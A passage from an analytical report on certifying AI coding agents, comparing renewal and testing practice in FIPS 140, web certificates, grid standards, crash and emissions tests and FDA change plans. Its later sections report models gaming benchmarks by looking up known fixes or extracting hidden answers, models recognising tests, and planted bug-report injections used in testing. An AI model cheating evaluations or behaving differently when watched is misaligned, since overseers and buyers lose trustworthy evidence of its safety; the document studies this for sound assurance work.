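The last three rows come from CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which passed that April with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four browser makers voted for it. Hicks (2026) notes in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that the first cut is already in force. Website owners got eleven months' notice of that cut and almost four years' notice of the last. The sponsors said they had published the whole schedule at the start so that people could plan and the Forum could still change course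 if problems appeared.

They argued that expiry is more dependable than withdrawal. To withdraw a certificate, somebody has to notice the problem, the issuer has to act, and every browser has to learn about it, whereas an expiry date is in the certificate itself. Withdrawal had gone badly in July 2024, when the issuer DigiCert discovered a mistake in how it had checked some customers' control of their addresses, which affected about 83,000 certificates. An old Forum rule gave DigiCert 24 hours to withdraw them, but most certificate owners had never had to act on that rule. Some customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, couldn't replace their certificates in time, and one obtained a court order to stop DigiCert from withdrawing its certificates.

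When certificates last 47 days, an owner will renew nearly eight times a year. Few people will do that by hand, so owners will install software to do it. The same software can replace a certificate overnight when an issuer makes a mistake, and each routine renewal tests that it works.

The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained in 2025 because it thought the step from 100 to 47 days was too drastic. Helme reproduces its statement in *Shorter certificates are coming*. TWCA accepted that shorter lifetimes reduce risk, but said that nobody could show users how much risk would remain at 100 days. It also feared that some owners who failed to automate renewal would give up encrypted connections. By the arithmetic above, the last step saves at most 143 days after a change in the rules, compared with 854 for the move from 825-day to 398-day certificates. Much of the burden of achieving this smaller gain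 falls on the owners least able to automate.

### The power-grid standard that never took effect

The companies that run the North American electricity grid must follow security standards called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP). An industry-funded body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts them and its industry members vote on them. In the United States they become binding only when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to change one, but can't write one itself. NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and can fine them. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by one group of companies.

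The early versions let each company decide which of its facilities were critical, and the rules applied only to those. In a 2009 survey by NERC, only 29% of the companies that owned or operated power stations reported at least one critical asset. Version 4 replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, which covered power stations above a certain output, for example. FERC approved it in April 2012, and companies had until 1 April 2014 to comply.

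NERC was already writing version 5, which sorted systems into high, medium and low impact instead of critical or not. NERC submitted it in January 2013 and proposed that companies skip version 4. In April FERC indicated that it would probably agree. In August it postponed version 4 by six months, and on 22 November 2013 it approved version 5 and cancelled version 4, which had not yet taken effect. By then, companies had been under orders to prepare for version 4 for nineteen months.

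Some of that preparation was still useful, since a locked control room is more secure under any version. But the two versions differed on "blackstart" power stations, which can start without outside power and help restore the grid after a blackout. Version 4 classed them as critical, while Version 5 put them in the low-impact group, with far lighter duties. An owner that had budgeted in 2012 to fully protect a blackstart station had paid, or planned to pay, for controls that the final rules didn't require there. Nobody seems to have published a total for such spending.

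The drafters moved blackstart stations down partly because the cost of compliance was driving owners out of that business. In their notes to version 5, they mention a region that lost a quarter of its blackstart resources after the first version of the standards. A strict requirement had made the grid harder to restart, and correcting it was a good reason to issue a new version, even at an inconvenient time.

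Skipping version 4 also hurt security. Version 3 let companies decide for themselves what was critical. Version 4 should have ended that practice, but it continued for more than two years after that, until version 5 replaced version 3.

Version 5 also needed correcting. Seventeen of its requirements told companies to "identify, assess, and correct" their own shortcomings, which FERC found too vague to audit. It told NERC to clarify or remove the wording. The corrected standards were due to take effect on 1 July 2016, three months after the rest of version 5. This time FERC postponed the rest to the same date, so that companies wouldn't have to prepare for two versions in quick succession. NERC has since revised the CIP standards one at a time instead of reissuing the whole set, so a company whose work concerns only one standard can ignore changes to the others.

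### Yearly certificates in Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. The National Cyber Security Centre sets the requirements, and a company called IASME runs the scheme. An organisation answers a questionnaire, an assessor marks it, and the certificate lasts twelve months. For the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

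IASME publishes each new set of questions some months before it takes effect. New sets came into use in January 2022, April 2023, April 2025 and April 2026. An organisation that opened its application before the change has six months to finish under the old questions, and its certificate then lasts a year. About eighteen months after a change, every valid certificate is therefore based on the newer questions, because the older certificates have expired without anyone having to cancel them.

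The 2022 revision, the largest until then, was less smooth. IASME announced it only about two months ahead. Organisations got an extra year, later extended by three months, to meet some of the hardest requirements, including a second login step for ordinary users of cloud services. The 2026 questions are stricter about that step. An organisation now fails outright if a cloud service offers it and the organisation hasn't switched it on.

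The requirement that organisations install fixes for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days of release hardly needs revising. It automatically covers each new fix, so new attacks can be addressed without a new version. It also avoids the conflict in FIPS 140, since an organisation would lose this certificate by not patching.

The scheme is mostly voluntary. Since October 2014, central government has required the certificate for some of its contracts, and other customers may ask for it, but everyone else can go without. In the government's 2025 survey of cyber security breaches, only about 3% of businesses said they held it.

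The best-known evidence for the scheme is the government's figure of 92% fewer insurance claims. If the controls had no effect, the organisations that adopted them would have to be so careful already that they made only 8% as many claims as the rest, or 16% if the controls halved claims. Selection alone would have to be extreme to produce the government's figure, so the controls probably do something, but a modest effect combined with strong selection could produce it too. Small British organisations also get a basic insurance policy with their certificate, and if the comparison includes these policies, some holders may not claim because they have forgotten they are insured.

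Two other pieces of evidence partly avoid this problem. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the scheme's controls would stop attackers from exploiting 200 known vulnerabilities in small firms' networks. The controls blocked or weakened nearly all the attacks, but this assumes that firms apply them properly, and an assessor who only reads a questionnaire can't be sure of that. The wealth manager St. James's Place required the advice firms in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Those firms didn't volunteer, which removes the most obvious kind of selection. But there was no comparison group, and St. James's Place may have tightened other security measures at the same time.

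### What carries over to AI agents

| | Time between versions | Notice | How the old version ends | Enforcement | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 | 18 years | Over seven years from announcement to the end of 140-2 | Certificates become historical and cover existing systems only | Federal purchasing | Reviewers couldn't keep up |
| Website certificates | Several ballots a year | Eleven months to four years for the latest cuts in certificate life | Old certificates expire | Browsers reject certificates or drop the issuer | Owners couldn't replace faulty certificates quickly |
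| NERC CIP | 6 to 25 months from 2008 to 2013 | About two years | One date for everyone | Audits and fines | Companies prepared for a version that FERC cancelled |
| Cyber Essentials | 12 to 24 months since 2022 | Usually some months | Certificates expire within a year | Customers, chiefly the government | Few businesses take part |

All these schemes rely heavily on checks with an agreed answer. When a laboratory tests an encryption algorithm, it feeds in a key and a message, and the algorithm's specification fixes what must come out. When an issuer checks who controls a web address, it can ask the applicant to publish a random number there. In both cases, two competent assessors would reach the same result. For a coding agent there is no agreed set of malicious bug reports and no agreed pass mark, and the agent may behave differently when a tester repeats the same attack. Knowing only which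 version of the standard an agent met is therefore less informative than knowing the same about a FIPS module, so the agent's certificate should also identify the set of tests and its date.

Agreed tests also have limits. Bakhtina points out that researchers found three serious cryptographic flaws, ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail, in certified products. If certified encryption can have such flaws, a clean test result for an agent deserves more caution.

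This difference also limits how far agent standards can copy the 47-day certificate. A first AIUC-1 certification takes four to ten weeks, so a 47-day certificate could expire before the next audit finished. But parts of the audit resemble the check on a web address. Software can verify every night that the coding agent's environment holds no production passwords, that its network connection is closed and that its tools match the approved list. Certificates for those facts could last a few days and renew automatically. Findings that need a person's judgement, such as whether the vendor would notice and handle a leak properly, would still be checked yearly.

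The FIPS queue is a more direct warning because its cause had little to do with cryptography. NIST set an end date for the old version without having enough reviewers to move everyone to the new one. Suppose 200 agents hold a certificate and a full audit takes one team six weeks. Auditing them all against a new version within three months would take about 92 teams working without a break, while doing it within a year would take about 23. Few firms are authorised to audit against AIUC-1, so its owner should count the available teams before announcing a deadline, and limit reassessment to the requirements that changed.

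FedRAMP's policy on patches can apply in part to AI agents. A vendor that discovers a hole in its coding agent's defences shouldn't have to leave it open until the next audit to keep its certificate. The standard can require the vendor to install the fix, report it and submit it for testing by a set date. FedRAMP could adopt this rule because many patches don't change the tested functions and automated tests can recheck the algorithms. Narrowing an agent's network permissions is a comparable fix, but replacing its model can change everything the agent does. Medical-device regulators have dealt with a version of that problem by approving certain changes beforehand.

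NERC's experience is more relevant to AIUC-1, which is updated every three months, than to a standard that changes every few years. By the time a vendor has finished preparing for one version of AIUC-1, the next is usually close to publication. AIUC could mark which requirements it expects to keep for at least a year and which are under review, so that vendors could invest in meeting the first group.

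AI agents differ most from websites in how certificates are enforced. A browser checks a website's certificate every time someone opens a page and automatically rejects an expired one. The buyer of an AI agent usually sees its certificate once, during procurement. Expiry dates would have more effect if the buyer's systems refused to give an agent access to a repository once its certificate had expired. This would require machine-readable certificates and a public register to check them against.

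## What happens when products are built to pass the test?

Even a valid certificate can mislead a buyer if the vendor designed the product around the test. Vendors have good reason to do this, and it needn't be dishonest, because tests exist to make products better. Designing for the test becomes a problem when the product improves only under test conditions. The best evidence comes from cars, because outsiders can buy them and crash them in ways the makers didn't plan for.

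### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit funded by car insurers, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the "small overlap" test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier with only 25% of its front width, on the driver's side. This imitates clipping a tree or utility pole. The impact bypasses most of the car's main front structure, and most models did badly at first. By 2016, thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

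IIHS tested whether passengers had benefited too by running the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings (*Small overlap gap*, 2016).

| Model | Passenger-side result | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Similar |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Acceptable | Almost identical, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
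| Honda CR-V (2015) | Acceptable | Slightly worse |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Acceptable | Clearly worse |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Marginal | Clearly worse |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Marginal | Crushed up to 10 inches further in |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Poor | Crushed up to 13 inches further in |

Six of the seven models lost their good rating, but that overstates how many makers had favoured the tested side. IIHS thought the small structural differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests, and the steering and pedal mountings brace the driver's side of any car. Four models had a large structural difference between the two sides. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see a difference in only two of the four. The makers of the other two had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, which isn't visible, so an auditor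 who inspected the design without crashing the car would have missed it.

IIHS also ran its older test, with a 40% overlap, on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Other organisations run that test in countries where the driver sits on the right, so a maker that sells the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. At the time, only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it tested only the driver's side, which was the only side the RAV4 protected well in that crash. Two cars are a small sample, but this pattern is hard to explain unless the tests influenced the design.

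The makers had also followed the advice of IIHS, which had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more models quickly, since every car on the road has a driver. IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top award for 2018. In the first round, ten of thirteen midsize cars earned a good rating and none had a marginal or poor structure, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). The comparison with the SUVs isn't exact, because these cars were newer and of a different class. Some makers were slower to respond. Ford reinforced only the driver's side of its Escape for 2017, and the car got a poor rating in 2018, as The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reported.

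IIHS did not have time to crash-test every car it wanted to rate, so it accepted automakers' own footage and data from the passenger-side test and ran occasional audit tests. An agent standard with too few auditors could usefully do the same, provided the audits are frequent enough to deter cheating.

Designing for the test did save lives on the tested side. According to IIHS (2025), the driver of a car with a good driver-side rating is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash of any kind than the driver of a car rated poor. In the original side-impact test, a good rating goes with a 70% lower risk of the driver dying in a left-side crash, again compared with a poor rating. Safer cars may attract more careful drivers, so the tests may not account for the whole difference.

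A test no longer helps buyers choose between cars when most of them do well in it. IIHS has retired several tests and made others harder. According to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021), the side test it introduced that year involves 82% more crash energy than the old one, and only one of the first twenty small SUVs earned a good rating. IIHS kept running the old test until 2022, so for a while buyers could see results from both.

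Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, tightens its requirements on a schedule that makers know in advance. Five stars from one year therefore don't mean the same as five from another, so it publishes the year with each rating. Fiat's Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005. The ageing model got none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017, partly because it lacked crash-avoidance technology that had since become common. The car hadn't become more dangerous, but buyers in 2017 could get much better protection from other cars.

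An assessor could repeat the passenger-side experiment on a coding agent at a much lower cost. Suppose the published test plants malicious instructions in bug reports, and an agent resists all of them. The assessor could move the same instructions to a code comment, a software library's documentation or a file name. If the agent then leaks a dummy password, the vendor has protected it only in the places the published test covers.

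### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of carmakers' new cars, as measured in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared these official values with fuel use on the road for more than a decade. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) used data on about 1.1 million cars from eight countries and found that road emissions exceeded the official values by about 9% for cars registered in 2001 and 42% for those registered in 2016. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) gives lower figures for the same years, 4% and 37%, but almost the same increase.

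Any laboratory test will differ from real driving. Buyers and governments could have corrected for a constant gap, but the gap grew, which means that part of each year's official improvement did not occur in real driving. Carmakers could lawfully prepare a car to do well on the test, for example by fully charging its battery beforehand, and they had years to learn what worked.

The EU first responded by introducing a new test cycle, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which began replacing the old one in 2017. It made the official values much more realistic, but the gap between official and real-world values has started growing again. Since 2021, new cars with engines have also had to have a meter that records their lifetime fuel consumption. Díaz and colleagues analysed the readings from about 8 million cars and found that the gap for cars other than plug-in hybrids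 rose from 18% for those registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023. Drivers who log their fuel on a German website reported smaller gaps, of about 11% to 12%, perhaps because people who keep such records drive more economically. Field checks that rely on volunteers can therefore make a product look better than it is.

The rise was only one percentage point in two years, but Díaz and colleagues estimate a larger change since 2018. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by about 1%.

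Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap for a different reason. In 2023 they emitted about five times their official value on the road, mainly because the test procedure assumes that owners drive on electricity far more than they do. Carmakers can benefit from this error without tampering with anything. The EU will adjust the assumption in 2027. It has also asked the European Commission to study a mechanism that would correct each carmaker's results for its gap, so that carmakers would no longer gain from improvements that appear only in the laboratory.

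In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise a laboratory test and reduce emissions during it. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the higher emissions on the road by driving cars with portable measuring equipment. Since September 2017, new models in the EU have also had to pass a road test with such equipment for pollutants including nitrogen oxides, although the EU at first allowed them 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

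### Faulty tests for coding agents

The best-known tests of coding agents are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Benchmarks measure ability, while an assurance test is used to judge whether an agent is safe enough. Both need realistic tasks, a controlled environment and a reliable way to score the result.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects. The agent receives a bug report and the repository as it was before the fix. It writes a patch, and hidden tests check whether the patch works. OpenAI released this set in 2024 after experts had removed faulty problems from a larger one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had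 serious faults. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for features the agent hadn't been asked to add.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set, not counting any among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. A model would rarely solve such a problem through ability alone, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so the models had probably seen them in training.

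OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and retracted the advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents working under human supervision had found faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers in 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set. Some of those had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

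OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, also found a large share of faulty tasks and estimated that 15% to 24% of the set is unsolvable.

Faulty tests matter more in certification than in a ranking. If 30% of the tasks in an assurance test were broken, a vendor could fail because of the assessor's mistake, or pass because the test missed the leak it was supposed to detect. These errors don't cancel out, because only a vendor that wrongly fails will complain.

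METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had actually adopted. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed the automatic tests. They rejected some patches for style, but others didn't fix the bug or broke something else. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model dated from 2025, so the figure may not describe current agents in normal use. It does suggest that the gap between automatic scores and maintainers' judgement can be as large as the one for car emissions.

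### When an agent looks up the answer

Agents can also search for the answers during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's team at Cursor, which makes coding tools, used a second model to examine 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the repository's history. The team then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the test again.

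| Model | Normal test | Sealed test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor has a commercial interest in how rival models score, but it reported the largest drop for its own.

Opus 4.8's score fell less than the 63% would suggest. Retrieved answers accounted for about 55 points of its score, but it lost only 14 points without them, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks unaided. Looking up a fix is also not always wrong, because a programmer who found a published solution to a customer's bug would normally be expected to use it. Whether it counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure, which the assessor should decide before the test begins.

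METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it measured the task length at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time, known as the model's time horizon. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

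METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

Discarding such attempts would be the worst choice for a certificate, because an agent that breaks a task's rules to get a better score may also break its operator's rules to finish a job. The assessor should report each case as a finding. A standard should also fix the scoring rule and the wording of the instructions in advance. Jain's team saw more attempts to find answers when it told the model to keep working without stopping, so a vendor that could choose the instructions could influence the result.

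### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often recognise a test without anyone having set out to teach them, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best in its family.

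Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. In some experiments, models have behaved differently when they appeared to believe they were being evaluated. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested. But a model can recognise a test without stating it, so this finding doesn't settle whether recognising a test changes what models do.

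The direction of the error is also uncertain, so an assessor can't simply subtract a safety margin from the score. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave worse in a test because it realises that nothing it does there has real consequences. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) instead recommends narrowing the assessor's claim, since test scores alone can't show how much a model's behaviour in a test differs from its behaviour in use. An assessor of the coding agent could certify that it leaked nothing in a test environment, and say separately whether anyone had checked it in a live project.

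Assessors can at least remove the obvious clues. A repository that has no history, a single bug report and a password called "dummy" doesn't look like real work. A copy of a working project with a realistic-looking password would be harder to distinguish from real work.

### What a clean result proves

The 0.3% limit for an agent that resists 1,000 planted bug reports is one case of a general rule. An agent with failure rate *p* resists *n* independent attacks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

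(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. After 5,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. One failure in those 5,000 trials would raise it to about 0.095%. Halving the bound takes twice as many failure-free trials, and a bound of one in a million takes three million.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. A tester can produce 5,000 malicious bug reports by writing 50 and generating 100 variations of each. If an agent that resists one variation nearly always resists the other 99, the tester learns little more than they would from 50 trials, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.06%. A certificate that mentions thousands of tests should therefore also state how many different kinds of attack they included.

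The bound also assumes that the test attacks are new to the vendor and drawn from the same range as those the agent will face. If AIUC's testers reused the attacks that had exposed gaps before the audit, a clean result would mostly show that the vendor had fixed those gaps.

New kinds of attack fall outside that range. Let *q* be the share of hostile bug reports that use a new method, and *r* the rate at which it succeeds. The agent's overall failure rate is then

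(1 − *q*) × (failure rate for old attacks) + *q* × *r*.

The 5,000 trials put an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate for old attacks, but they don't measure *r*, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Running five million more trials with the old attacks wouldn't narrow that range. If one hostile report in fifty uses the new attack and it works half the time, the new attack alone causes failures in 1% of all hostile reports, about 17 times the bound.

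Attackers also choose *q*. The proportion of car crashes on the passenger side stays roughly the same whatever carmakers do, because nobody is aiming for the weaker side. But once an attacker learns that a new method works on a popular coding agent, nearly every attack may use it, and the failure rate approaches *r*. The bound can stop being useful within days, even though the agent, the certificate and the arithmetic haven't changed.

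### Ways to refresh a test

Four remedies make it harder to build a product only for the test.

| Remedy | Main cost | Comparison between years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tests | Writing tasks privately and keeping them from leaking | Good while they stay secret | Outsiders can't find faulty tasks |
| Rotating tests | New tasks for every round | Poor, unless some old tasks return | New tasks may be easier or harder |
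| Random field checks | Access to customers' systems and expert reviewers | Fairly good if the sampling method stays the same | Rare failures seldom appear |
| Adaptive red teams | Skilled attackers for every agent | Poor | Results depend on who attacks, and for how long |

A secret test can stay the same for years, which makes it the best of the four for showing trends. SWE-bench Pro is already partly secret. Besides its 731 public tasks, it has 858 whose results are never published and 276 from private code, according to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*. But outsiders could find the faults in the public tasks only because they could read them. An agent standard could therefore let an independent reviewer read its secret tests. It could also let a vendor see a test it failed and appeal if the test is faulty. The assessor would retire the test once the vendor had seen it. Tests can also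 become less secret with use, because a vendor whose own servers run the agent can record every task the assessor sends.

Rotating the tests limits the damage from a leak. To keep results comparable over time, testers can repeat some old tasks in each new round. If an agent fails 1% of the repeated attacks in both June and September, but 4% of the new ones, the new attacks are probably harder. Testers have to keep the repeated attacks secret too, or vendors will learn to block exactly those. They will also have to replace the repeated attacks gradually. Rotation takes a lot of work because each task needs checking. OpenAI had five engineers review every suspect task in SWE-bench Pro, and a quarterly standard would need that kind of effort four times a year.

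Random field checks almost entirely avoid the problem of agents recognizing tests, because the agent is doing real work. For a coding agent, experts could review a random sample of the changes it made for customers. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean reviews would show that fewer than 1% of its changes have faults the reviewers can spot. That limit is adequate for poor code but far too weak for leaked credentials, which may occur only once in 100,000 tasks but do serious harm. Like the fuel meters in cars, software could cover far more cases, by searching everything the agent sends out for the operator's passwords. Field checks also need customers' consent, and those who agree may be more careful than the rest.

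An adaptive red team is a group of testers who study one agent's defences and change their attacks in response. Of the four remedies, it comes closest to what a determined attacker would do and has the best chance of finding a new kind of attack before criminals use it. David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). He sells the alternative to such benchmarks, so he isn't neutral. But he also suggests measuring how much effort or money an attack takes, which would make red-team results easier to compare. A buyer learns more from "the team needed 40 hours to obtain a password" than from "the team succeeded". But if the next team needs four hours, the agent may have become weaker, or the team may have had better tools.

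For the coding agent, secret, rotating attacks and a red team are most needed to test the requirement on leaked credentials. Field checks work better for code quality, because faults in the code are common enough to show up in a sample. The ban on production passwords needs none of these, because the only way to pass a nightly automated check for the passwords is to remove them.

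## Does a certificate still hold after the agent has changed?

A test result describes the agent on the day of the test. By August, a coding agent that resisted every planted bug report in May might have a new model, two more tools and a rewritten prompt. The assessor must then decide whether the May certificate still applies, and buyers need a way to find out.

### What a certificate covers

An agent's certificate covers a specific set of parts in a specific setting. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose certificates that depend on the agent's model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The coding agent's certificate would identify the model version, the prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), the tools, and the permissions to read the repository, run code and propose changes. It would also list safeguards, such as a filter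 on incoming files and an isolated environment without network access.

The vendor doesn't control all of these changes. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes agents that employees without engineering training build for their own departments. Such an agent can get worse even though nobody has edited it, because the supplier updated the model, a tool's interface changed or a permission expired. In the legal department of a major aerospace company, nobody could say how anyone would notice if an agent there stopped working correctly, or who would be alerted.

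A professional vendor probably monitors its agent better, but it depends on outsiders in the same way.

| Change | Who causes it | Possible effect on the coding agent | How the vendor could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model changes but keeps its name | The model's supplier | The agent obeys planted instructions it used to ignore | Request a fixed version and rerun a few attacks every night |
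| A tool's output gains new fields | The firm that runs the tool | Bug reports arrive with attachments that the filter doesn't screen | Compare the output format with a saved copy |
| The agent gets access to more repositories | The customer's administrator | The agent can read a second project, which contains passwords | Compare actual permissions with the certified list |
| A permission expires | Nobody in particular | A security scan stops running, but the agent keeps proposing changes | Raise an alert when the scan returns no result |

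The strictest response is to void the certificate whenever any part changes, as *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes. Suppose the coding agent has eight outside dependencies and each changes twice a year. A change then occurs every 23 days on average, while a first AIUC-1 certification takes at least four weeks. If the assessor started again after every change, the agent would usually change again before the audit finished.

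### Sorting changes by their effect on the evidence

Common Criteria, which certifies the security of IT products, can extend a certificate to later versions of a product without a full new evaluation. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the scheme's development board (CCDB), sets out the procedure. Common Criteria lists a newer version of the document from February 2024.

Under the 2021 text, the developer lists everything that has changed since the certified version. It then checks the evidence behind the certificate, including the design documents, tests and vulnerability analysis, and notes which items each change affects. It reruns its own tests and submits an impact analysis report, which the certification authority uses to decide whether the changes are minor or major. If they are minor, the authority adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a report on what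 changed. If they are major, an independent laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate.

The authority classifies a change as minor or major by its effect on the evidence, not by its size. A change to a few lines may undermine the evidence, while one that touches most of the product may leave it intact. A bug fix can therefore be minor or major. Moving the product to new hardware would probably be minor if the hardware lies outside the certified product and its interface stays the same. Adding or dropping a security requirement that the product claims to meet is a major change.

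The rule about hardware would be dangerous if applied to agents. A supplier can replace a language model without changing its interface, and the agent may then behave differently. A standard for agents therefore has to treat the model as part of the certified product, even if it runs on another company's servers.

The procedure also relies on the developer, who writes the analysis and has a commercial reason to call every change minor. The authority makes the decision, but if a developer released a new version every week, the authority would have to read about fifty reports a year. The European Union's own scheme, which builds on Common Criteria, offers a partial remedy by allowing a certificate to cover the developer's process for issuing patches. Once an assessor has examined that process, the developer can apply patches under it.

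Developers can generally keep adding versions to a certificate for two years. In Japan, an approved change doesn't move the expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*, so a vendor can't extend a certificate by making a series of small changes.

None of this addresses new attacks, because the impact analysis covers only changes to the product. Common Criteria has a separate procedure for those, called re-assessment, in which the original laboratory tests an unchanged product against current attack methods. It resembles AIUC's quarterly tests. The effect on the certificate depends on the result and on whether the holder agrees to publish that result.

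| Result | Holder publishes the report | Holder keeps the report private |
|---|---|---|
| The product resists attacks as well as the certificate claims | The authority extends the certificate | Nothing changes |
| It no longer does | The certificate keeps its expiry date, but the public learns the lower level of resistance | The authority moves the certificate to an archive |

The table gives holders a reason to publish even a bad result. But holders choose whether to request a re-assessment, so a company that expects to fail can avoid one. Vendors don't have that choice with AIUC's tests, which are compulsory.

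### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with medical software that improves through retraining. Makers normally have to file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would discourage frequent updates. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new submission.

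Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, now in title 21 of the U.S. Code. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't bring an unsafe or ineffective device to market by promising to improve it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changed device and require the maker to notify the agency if the device stops working as intended.

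Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the "predicate". If the predicate has a change plan, the law also lets a new applicant compare its device only with the version from before the planned changes. Otherwise, new devices could reach the market by comparison with modified versions that the FDA had never examined directly.

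FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for AI software should contain:

- a description of each planned modification, including its expected performance
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the modifications, with pass criteria set beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks

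The guidance covers both manual and automatic updates. It is not binding, and the FDA now dates it August 2025. But once a plan is authorised, the maker must implement updates exactly as the plan specifies, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If a change isn't in the plan or misses the pass criteria, the maker needs a new submission.

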